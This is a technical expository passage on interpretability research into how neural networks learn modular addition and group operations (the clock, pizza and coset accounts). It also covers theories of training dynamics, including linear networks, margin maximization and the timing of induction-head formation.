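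Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a seven-hour clock numbered 0 to 6, 3 + 6 makes 9, which wraps round to 2, so 3 + 6 is 2 modulo 7.

### The trigonometric solution

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing. The networks soon memorised the training pairs, but they started to answer the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

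The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in the trained weights places the numbers on a circle. Let p be the modulus, let k be a whole number called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. To add a and b, the network does the following:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

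   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

When c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p, so the score is 1. When p is prime, every other candidate scores less.

For 3 + 6 modulo 7 with k = 1, the number 3 is at (−0.90, 0.43) on the circle and 6 is at (0.62, −0.78). The first identity gives (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. The resulting point, (−0.22, 0.97), is the position of the number 2. The second column of the table lists the score of each candidate c, cos(2π(3 + 6 − c)/7).

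| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the correct answer, 2, scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours, 1 and 3. Frequency 2 gives those neighbours low scores, so adding the two columns increases the margin to 1.60. With a larger margin, the softmax assigns more probability to the correct answer.

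The problem is worse with a larger modulus. Modulo 113, frequency 14 gives a score of 0.998 to an answer that is wrong by 8. Frequency 35 rules out that answer by giving it −0.990. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores well on both frequencies, but frequency 52 gives it −0.65. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five frequencies, and their waves reinforce one another only at the right answer.

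Nanda and colleagues checked the explanation by intervening on the network. Ablating any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while ablating everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. They then repeated the analysis on four more networks that differed only in random seed.

| Network | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Original | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
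| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

All four use the trigonometric algorithm, but no frequency appears in more than two of the five networks. We should expect this, because multiplying every number by 2 modulo 113 keeps all the sums correct but turns a wave of frequency 2 into a wave of frequency 4. Multiplying by other numbers can turn any frequency into any other, so no frequency suits the task better than another. The seed can therefore strongly affect which frequencies a network uses, much as it affects which slot a head occupies.

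Because the explanation came from the original network, the other four serve as held-out instances. All four succeeded, which puts the lower bound on the share of networks trained with this recipe that learn the algorithm at 47 per cent. Nanda and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, the depth and the modulus, and found a version of the algorithm in every network trained with weight decay that generalised. The explanation fitted networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay less well. At the lowest dropout rate, the cosine formula accounted for only 71 to 74 per cent of the variation in the logits.

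### From addition to other groups

Chughtai and colleagues asked whether this algorithm is a special case of a broader one. Modular addition is the operation of a group, which is a set whose elements can be combined in pairs and undone by inverses. The 120 ways of shuffling five objects form another group, S₅, in which combining two shuffles means doing one after the other.

A representation of a group, in the mathematician's sense, assigns every element g a matrix ρ(g) so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Each finite group has a limited set of basic representations from which all the others can be built. The proposed algorithm turns a and b into matrices, multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each candidate c the score

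tr ρ(abc⁻¹)

where tr, the trace, adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which is what abc⁻¹ produces when c is the right answer. In modular addition, ρ(a) is a rotation through the angle wa, and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the earlier score. Each frequency is one representation.

Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination, for a total of 56 networks. Two groups were modular addition, two were the symmetries of regular polygons, and three were groups of permutations. They report that all the networks implement the algorithm. Matrices from a few representations account for nearly all the embedding weights, and removing the corresponding part of the computation destroys performance.

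They also trained 50 MLPs on S₅ with different random seeds to see which representations each network learned. Most learned two, typically the "sign" representation, which records only whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the "standard" one, which uses four-by-four matrices. Others learned more, or different ones. None of the 50 learned the six-dimensional representation, so we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 6 per cent of seeds would produce it.

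A representation's dimension only loosely predicted whether networks would learn it, although Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to favor simpler representations. Networks often learned five-dimensional representations, even though four dimensions are enough to tell all 120 shuffles apart. They also learned the standard representation more often than a variant of the same dimension that would have performed better with weights of the same total size. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs, despite having more parameters.

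These results are the basis for the verdict of weak but not strong universality. The mathematics of the group lets us list the family of possible circuits in advance, but examining one network doesn't tell us which of those circuits the next will use. The claim that every network belongs to the family is less secure than the total of 56 networks suggests, because they come from only 14 recipes. Four successes per recipe again give a lower bound of only 47 per cent on each recipe's success rate. The published fit is also an average over the four seeds, so it could hide a poor fit in one of them.

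### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a second algorithm for modular addition. They named the trigonometric solution the clock and the new one the pizza. Both begin by placing a and b on a circle. The clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this, because a head multiplies an attention weight by the information it copies. Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention was fixed to give every token the same weight, and which therefore could not multiply in this way.

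The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between a and b instead. On the seven-hour clock, 1 + 1 and 3 + 6 both equal 2. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is the point 1 itself, at an angle of 51 degrees and a distance of 1 from the centre. The midpoint of 3 and 6 is at 231 degrees and a distance of 0.22, so the two midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on this line, and each other answer has its own line, so the network only needs to determine which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint. This requires absolute values, each of which can be computed with two ReLU units, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

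The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. The clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both 1 + 1 and 3 + 6, while the pizza gives it 1 for 1 + 1 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6, because 3 and 6 are nearly opposite each other and their midpoint is close to the centre of the circle.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to define two measures that can classify a network automatically. *Distance irrelevance* is the spread of the right answers' logits among input pairs with the same a − b, relative to their spread over all pairs. It is low for a pizza because a − b accounts for much of the spread. *Gradient symmetricity* measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The two responses are alike in a pizza but generally not in a clock.

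| | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99% | 33% |
| Algorithm | Pizza | Clock |

Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers with different mixtures of the two kinds of attention to see where one algorithm gives way to the other. At a given width, networks switched from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention increased, and wider networks switched at a larger share. The researchers suggest that extra width improves the linear layers more than it improves attention. Some networks near the boundary may be hybrids that use some circles as clocks and others as pizzas.

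So a claim such as "one-layer transformers add with the clock algorithm" has to include the width, the kind of attention and how the networks were selected. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the share was 6 to 12 per cent for networks with two to four layers. The cut-off for a circle was strict, so some excluded networks may use less tidy circles, but others had embeddings along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left these mostly unexplained.

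The earlier tests were poorly suited to distinguishing the pizza from the clock. Ablating the key frequencies would ruin both, since both rely on circles. Fitting the clock's formula to the logits isn't decisive either. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the pizza network to one circle, the clock's formula still explained about 75 per cent of the variation in its logits, while the pizza's formula explained 99 per cent. Without the second result, the first would look like decent support for the clock. Some of Chughtai and colleagues' MLPs for modular addition might well be pizzas by these measures, because an MLP has no attention to do the clock's multiplication.

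### Cosets instead of matrices

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated Chughtai and colleagues' MLP experiments on shuffles of five and six objects, but concluded that matrix multiplication wasn't needed to explain the networks. In their account, neurons sort shuffles into cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, and its cosets are the equal-sized blocks we get by combining every member of the subgroup with one fixed element. In addition modulo 6, the subgroup {0, 3} has the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. Among shuffles of five objects (S₅), those that move the object in place 5 to place 1 form a coset.

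One kind of neuron detects whether two shuffles in a row have this effect. Suppose the first shuffle moves the object in place 5 to place j, and the second moves whatever is in place k to place 1. The object ends up in place 1 exactly when j equals k. The neuron adds one number for j and another for k:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for j | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
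| Number for k | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If j and k are both 2, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0. If j is 4 and k is 2, the sum is 4 and the neuron fires, which means the object has not ended up in place 1. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. The 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place together identify every shuffle. Stander and colleagues also found at least two neurons for even and odd shuffles in every network they trained.

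The two explanations are closer than the dispute suggests. For the standard representation, the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) equals the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. A network that checks the places one by one and adds up the matches therefore produces the same scores as one that multiplies matrices, so Chughtai and colleagues' evidence from the logits can't distinguish the two explanations. Their evidence from the neurons can't either, because the numbers in each row of the table average zero, and any function of this kind lies entirely within the standard representation. A coset neuron would therefore count as a "standard neuron" in their analysis.

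The explanations do differ about the values a neuron can take. A neuron that reads an arbitrary combination of entries from a four-by-four matrix could receive a different number for each of the 120 shuffles, while the coset neuron above receives only five. Stander and colleagues looked at each neuron's input from one shuffle at a time and found that almost every neuron had just a few distinct values, corresponding to the cosets of some subgroup. The matrix account doesn't predict this, so the finding is good evidence that the coset account describes the middle of the computation better, even if both accounts are right about its result.

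### Attempts at a single account

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, describe what they call a ρ-set circuit. A ρ-set is a finite set of vectors that the matrices of a representation shuffle among themselves. The standard representation of S₅ has a ρ-set of five vectors, one for each object. The matrix for a shuffle sends the fifth vector to the first exactly when the shuffle moves the fifth object to the first place, and the shuffles that do this form a coset. The same structure can therefore be described using either matrices or cosets.

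They tested their account with compact proofs. A compact proof uses an explanation to derive a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a particular network's weights, with less computation than running the network on every input (14,400 pairs for S₅). If the explanation leaves out something important, the guarantee will be weak. A weak guarantee doesn't necessarily refute the explanation, though, because the proof may have been too crude. Compact proofs are useful for testing an explanation on many networks because each network gets a number that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of whether a plot looks right.

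McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed an account that covers clocks, pizzas and MLPs. It builds on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, the only number in both cosets (sets of numbers that share a remainder). But a prime modulus such as 113 has no factors except 1 and itself, so it has no useful cosets to intersect.

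McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers at which a wave has similar values. The table for 3 + 6 contains two of them. The frequency 1 column is positive for 1, 2 and 3, and the frequency 2 column is positive for 2, 5 and 6. The only number in both sets is 2, the right answer. Real networks add the waves instead of intersecting sets, but each frequency narrows down the answer in a similar way.

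Their first piece of evidence is the form of the neurons. They trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, with both fixed and ordinary attention, over many hyperparameters and seeds. In the first layer, a neuron's input was nearly always close to the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b, both at the same frequency. In many of these networks, replacing the neurons with the fitted waves preserved perfect accuracy. Fitting neurons in later transformer layers also required waves in a + b. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also reports the two-wave form for first-layer neurons in MLPs and in transformers with either kind of attention, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic structure in diffusion models.

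The second part is a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. If m frequencies are chosen at random for a modulus n, the right answer leads every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here ρ is a probability, unrelated to the matrices above. For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the right-hand side is about 5.2, so six frequencies are enough. A modulus ten times as large needs only about two more. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, both prime and composite, and a logarithmic curve fitted the number of frequencies very well.

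### What the abstract account still predicts

An account can be universal because it leaves out whatever differs between networks, as in Sun and Toneva's result about levels of detail. McCracken and colleagues prove that first-layer neurons activate on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that the theorem holds for every wave-shaped neuron. So once we know that the neurons are wave-shaped, the theorem adds no further evidence that networks share an algorithm.

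The way McCracken and colleagues arrived at their account also calls for some caution. They first expected networks with a composite modulus to learn exact cosets, but these networks often learned only one frequency that matched exact cosets, alongside others that didn't. They saw no meaningful difference between the two kinds of neuron and widened the definition to include both. But the wider account led to a new prediction about the number of frequencies, which could have failed.

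The exception is an MLP with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learns all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies. Theorists have proved that this solution gives the largest possible margin. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either an embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, but they don't know why. Their theorem explains why a few frequencies are enough, but not why some architectures learn only a few while others learn all of them.

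The account should also predict differences between seeds. All else being equal, a network with fewer frequencies should have a narrower lead and therefore a higher loss. Nanda and colleagues' five networks show no sign of this. The one with three frequencies has a test loss of 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, slightly below the 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ of the one with five. The theorem assumes that all waves have the same height, but the network with three frequencies seems to have taller waves, which offset their smaller number. Predicting how confident a particular network is therefore requires the height of its waves as well as their number.

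| Description | Where it holds | What it predicts about a network |
|---|---|---|
| A particular set of frequencies | One seed | Which frequencies to ablate to ruin its accuracy |
| Clock or pizza | Networks with circular embeddings; depends on attention and width | Whether its logits depend on a − b |
| Neurons as waves | Nearly all first-layer neurons that McCracken and colleagues fitted | That replacing them with fitted waves preserves accuracy |
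| A logarithmic number of frequencies | Networks with a trainable embedding or several hidden layers | Roughly how many frequencies it will use |

A researcher who wants to know what to look for in a new network can start with the general descriptions, but the order of the numbers also matters when looking for waves. Every non-zero number modulo 7 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents modulo 6: 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Earlier researchers had found no small set of frequencies in networks trained on modular multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the clock account to this task by using the exponents. A researcher who looked for waves in the ordinary order of the numbers could wrongly conclude that such a network works completely differently from one trained on addition.

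The general descriptions are too coarse to predict what happens when someone alters a network. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in each of their two main networks, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain values of a − b, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. Both networks had been perfectly accurate before, and both are instances of the same abstract algorithm. A developer compressing one of them would need to know whether it was a clock or a pizza to predict which sums it would start to get wrong.

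## Deriving a mechanism from the architecture and training rule

Counting how many trained networks use waves to add numbers does not explain why they do. For some simple networks, theorists can use the architecture, data and training rule to calculate what training will produce before anyone examines a trained network. Anyone who follows Lillicrap and Kording in studying these three factors needs such a theory to learn which mechanisms they lead to.

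### The order in which a linear network learns

A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no nonlinear functions between them. It can compute only what a single layer could, yet its training shows long plateaus and sudden improvements, much like that of ordinary networks. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out how such a network learns.

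Suppose a network with one hidden layer has to predict five properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Four of the properties are +1 for the animals and −1 for the plants. The fifth is +1 for the canary, −1 for the salmon and 0 for the plants. A singular value decomposition splits the correlations between items and properties into independent patterns, or modes, each with a strength s. The animal–plant mode has a strength of 4, because four properties share it, and the canary–salmon mode has a strength of 1.41.

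For one mode, let a be the weight from the input to the hidden layer and b the weight from there to the output. With a small learning rate, gradient descent changes them according to

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)  and  τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where t counts passes through the data and τ is one divided by the learning rate. Each weight's rate of change is proportional to the other weight, so both change slowly while they are small. If they start out equal, their product u = ab, which measures how much of the mode the network has learned, follows

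τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

So u stays near zero for a while, rises steeply and levels off at s. The time it takes to get from a starting value u₀ to half of s is

t = (τ/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

With u₀ = 0.001, the network has half learned the animal–plant mode at 1.04τ and the weaker canary–salmon mode at 2.57τ. At 1.04τ, the canary–salmon mode has reached only about 1 per cent of its final strength. We can therefore predict that the network will distinguish animals from plants well before it distinguishes a canary from a salmon.

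The solution is exact only if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and each mode starts with its own direction in the hidden layer, perpendicular to the others, so that the modes don't interact. Small random initial weights don't quite meet the second condition, but Saxe and colleagues found in simulations that the predicted curves were still a good approximation. A network with tanh nonlinearities behaved similarly on their task, though they expected this to depend on the problem.

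The order can change if the modes start at different strengths. If the canary–salmon mode starts at 0.5 instead of 0.001, the network half learns it at 0.21τ, long before it half learns the animal–plant mode. The prediction therefore doesn't apply to a network that has already learned something, such as a pretrained one.

The solution also shows which properties instances share and which depend on the seed. Any set of perpendicular directions in the hidden layer can carry the modes, so two instances can learn the modes in the same order even though their individual units look unrelated. If the hidden layer is too narrow for every mode, the only stable outcome is to keep the strongest ones. With a single hidden unit, our example network would end up distinguishing only animals from plants.

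Linear networks can't represent most of the functions that neural networks are useful for. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) applies the same approach to ReLU networks by analysing them in terms of linear modules.

### Why training favours waves in modular addition

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, prove that for one kind of network, waves are the best way to add modulo a prime p. The network has one hidden layer, no biases, and units that square their input:

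f(a, b) = Σᵢ (uᵢ(a) + vᵢ(b))² wᵢ

Neuron i has a weight uᵢ(a) for each value of a, a weight vᵢ(b) for each value of b, and a list wᵢ with a weight for each candidate answer. The margin is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer, for the pair of numbers where this lead is smallest. Doubling every weight would multiply the margin by eight without changing any answer, so the theorem compares networks of the same total size, measured by

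‖θ‖ = (Σᵢ ‖ωᵢ‖³)^(1/3)

where ‖ωᵢ‖ is the ordinary length of the list of all neuron i's weights. If there are at least 4(p − 1) neurons and the data contain every pair of numbers, any network with the largest possible margin has two properties:

- Each active neuron uses a single frequency, and its three sets of weights are all cosine waves of that frequency.
- At least one neuron uses each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies.

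An earlier theorem shows that if the loss includes a penalty on this measure of size, the networks with the lowest possible loss approach the largest margin as the penalty shrinks towards zero. Neither theorem guarantees that gradient descent will find such a network.

The proof treats the problem as a game in which one player picks a network and an opponent decides how much weight to give each pair of numbers. If a network has the largest average lead when all pairs are weighted equally, and no other weighting would lower its average lead, then no network has a larger margin.

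To find the best neurons against equal weights, Morwani and colleagues replace the best wrong answer with the average wrong answer. The lead then splits into a contribution from each neuron, which depends on the product of the strengths of u, v and w at each frequency. A neuron with strength 1 at one frequency in all three contributes 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, in simplified units. If it spreads the same total size evenly over two frequencies, each strength is 0.71 and the contribution falls to 2 × 0.71³ = 0.71. Concentrating on one frequency is therefore best.

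Next, they combine such neurons so that the right answer leads by the same amount for every pair of inputs and all the wrong answers tie. The average wrong score then equals the highest wrong score, so replacing one with the other makes no difference. The wrong answers tie only when every frequency is included. Modulo 7, frequencies 1 and 2 together give the wrong answers to 3 + 6 scores between −1.12 and 0.40. Including frequency 3 brings all of those scores to −0.50 and the right answer's score to 3.

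Networks trained with squaring units and the theorem's penalty matched the theorem closely. Almost all of each neuron's strength was at one frequency, every frequency appeared, and the margin approached the predicted maximum. With ReLU units and an ordinary penalty on squared weights, which the theorem doesn't cover, about 90 per cent of a typical neuron's strength was at one frequency.

The preference for waves comes from the penalty on the weights. The architecture also allows other solutions. Morwani and colleagues construct a network of the same form that gets every sum right without concentrating on a few frequencies, but its margin is smaller.

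A similar theorem for shuffles of five objects predicts that a network will use every representation except the trivial one, and a trained network with squaring units did so. None of the 50 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on these shuffles learned the six-dimensional representation, but the results don't conflict, because those networks had ReLU units and trained embeddings. Generalizing from the 50 networks alone would have given the wrong prediction for the network with squaring units.

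### When induction heads form

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the original study of how induction heads form found that they appear abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that they appear in seven Pythia models at around step 1,000 of 143,000, or about two billion tokens.

These numbers aren't constants of the transformer architecture. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different batch sizes B (the number of sequences per update) and context sizes C (the number of tokens per sequence). They fitted the number of updates before the heads start to form as

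U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

| Batch size | Context size | Updates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 16 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |

Model size had no significant effect between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. This fits Trott's finding that heads attending to the preceding token form at about the same step in Pythia models of different sizes, since those models are all trained on the same number of tokens per update. Repeating six of the configurations with two more seeds changed the results little.

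The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986, partly because Aoyama and colleagues calculated both by multiplying a count of updates by BC. BC ranged from about 500 to 2 million, so the two numbers would correlate even if the equation predicted the updates poorly.

Whether induction heads form depends on the training data. Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which they controlled how often a token A reappeared after an earlier "A B", and how often B followed it again. When 10 per cent of tokens were such repeats of A, induction heads formed if B followed at least 30 per cent of the time, but not at 10 or 20 per cent. Models trained on natural text with a context of 16 tokens or fewer never formed them.

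The equation describes a pattern without deriving it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) gives a derivation for a simplified transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. The network receives N pairs of items and labels, followed by one of the items again, and has to output that item's label. All the weights start at zero, and each update uses the average gradient over the whole data distribution.

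The items and labels are random vectors with no preferred direction, so rotating them leaves the distribution unchanged. The average gradient can't prefer a direction either, which restricts the weights to a few simple patterns. Muşat and colleagues prove that 19 numbers describe the whole network throughout training, however many weights it has. In their experiments, only three of the 19 ended up large, and together these make an induction head:

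- α makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β makes the repeated item attend to the label that has found a matching item.
- γ copies that label to the output.

Under further assumptions, including that only α, β and γ can change, they prove that γ forms first, then β, then α, the reverse of the order in which the network uses them. Before attention has learned anything, it averages over the whole context. The right label is a small part of that average, but enough for γ to start growing. Once γ is in place, attending to the right label becomes useful, so β grows, and α then grows for a similar reason. The total time grows with N², so doubling a long context roughly quadruples the time.

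*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) also proves that an induction head can form in this order, but its training procedure fixes the order by training the second layer's output weights for one step, then that layer's key weights for one step, then the first layer's key weights for one step. Pythia's early checkpoints are too far apart to test the order in a language model.

Aoyama and colleagues found that in language models, longer contexts led to induction heads after fewer updates, the opposite of the predicted effect. They suggest that a longer context makes the right earlier token harder to find, as in the simplified task, but also supplies more tokens per update and more repeated pairs. In their setting, the last two effects seem to outweigh the first.

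Theory and experiment agree better on why the heads appear suddenly. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training rather than concentrated around the jump. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95 per cent of the samples in that window. The linear network shows how this can happen, since u rises steeply even though the data never change. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) held chosen activations fixed throughout training on synthetic data and identified three interacting subcircuits behind the jump. These subcircuits also help explain how the timing of the jump depends on the data.

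Ablating an induction head in a fully trained model shows that the model relies on the head at that point, but not that the head's formation created the ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the original researchers therefore sought causal evidence by changing the architecture. They built the record of the preceding token, which normally takes a layer of its own, into the attention calculation, and the circuit could then form in a single layer.

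There is good evidence that induction heads form early in real language models, and that batch size, context size and repetition in the text affect when or whether they form. The proofs cover only simplified models. Aoyama and colleagues note that the largest language models are far bigger than any they tested.

### Averaging over weights

Other theories don't follow a training run at all. A Bayesian treatment starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible weights, and makes weights more probable the better they fit the data. With squared error, the result is

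P(θ | data) ∝ P(θ) exp(−β Σ (f(x) − y)² / 2)

where β sets how strongly errors count. Theorists can then calculate what a typical network from this distribution contains. For linear networks that learn to classify, *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (2024) derives how the units in the last hidden layer respond. Each unit's activation reflects the class labels with a strength that depends on the unit's output weights. Those weights follow a bell curve, so units respond in graded amounts instead of falling into distinct types.

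The network width that such a theory assumes limits what it can predict. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) shows that in the limit of infinite width, the last hidden layer's activations have the same distribution before and after learning, so a theory restricted to this limit can't predict learned features. Calculations for finite width avoid this problem. For example, *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (2025) finds measurable signs of feature learning when width grows in proportion to the amount of data.

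These averages describe trained networks only if training reaches each kind of network about as often as the distribution implies. The Rashomon set has the same weakness.

Unlike the theories above, work on random networks by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, averages over inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate one particular network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it. For instance, if a ReLU unit's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output can be calculated without samples as 0.40. Their method calculates such summaries of the units' values layer by layer, including the correlations between units and the departures from a bell curve.

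For random networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the better versions had about 10 to 100 times less squared error than sampling with the same amount of computation. The guarantee on their accuracy holds on average over random initial weights, so it is a claim about a population of networks, but only untrained ones. Wu and colleagues list trained networks as an open problem and think solving it will probably require information about how training changed the weights.

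### The case for studying training, and its limits

Biderman and colleagues argue that a science of AI must study training dynamics. They write that a finished model is a snapshot of a process, and that an account of the process applies to every model it produces. They would measure progress by whether researchers can predict a model's properties before its training run ends, intervene when a run is going wrong, and eventually design training recipes that reliably produce the properties they want.

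One example is neurons that respond to a single class of image, which once seemed a promising way to interpret networks. Researchers later found that these neurons harmed performance, and a study of training explained them as a remnant of its early stages. Someone who examined only finished networks could have found such neurons in every one and still misjudged their importance.

Biderman and colleagues add that successful prediction isn't enough for understanding, because researchers can fit a curve to past runs without knowing what causes their results. Aoyama and colleagues' equation is open to this criticism. Muşat and colleagues' derivation does identify a cause, but for a much simpler network.

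The obvious objection is that the derivations all cover linear networks, a single layer of squaring units, or a transformer whose weights start at zero. Deployed language models are far more complicated and are trained in several stages, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each later stage starts from weights that already encode a great deal, and a head start of this kind was enough to reverse the order of learning in the canary example.

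Biderman and colleagues recognise the difficulty for social bias, where each stage could amplify, preserve or dampen the bias left by the previous one. They also cite evidence that models rely less on induction heads as they memorise tasks in their weights. A theory could therefore correctly predict that a mechanism will form but be wrong about whether the finished model uses it.

Biderman and colleagues argue that partial theories can guide expectations about neural networks despite their complexity, and that randomness doesn't rule out theory, since thermodynamics and genetics have statistical laws for random processes. Simon (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, likewise defends solvable, idealised settings as a source of intuition about realistic ones. At present, these settings offer little more than intuition, since nobody can derive the circuits of a deployed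 model. Derivations are more useful for identifying which parts of a training recipe matter, because researchers can then vary those parts in networks that are too complicated for the proofs.

If all nine networks in a survey use waves, we can infer that most networks trained with that recipe do, but we don't know why a tenth should, or what will happen if someone removes the penalty on the weights. A derivation such as the margin theorem adds a reason to expect agreement and identifies the penalty as something to vary.

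A network outside a theorem's conditions may still behave as the theorem predicts, as the ReLU networks nearly did. To predict disagreement, we need to know that a condition is necessary or that changing it leads to a different result. The linear theory shows the latter for initial weights that favour a weaker mode. The evidence that induction heads need enough context is experimental, but it supports an equally definite prediction that a language model trained on sequences of 16 tokens shouldn't have any.
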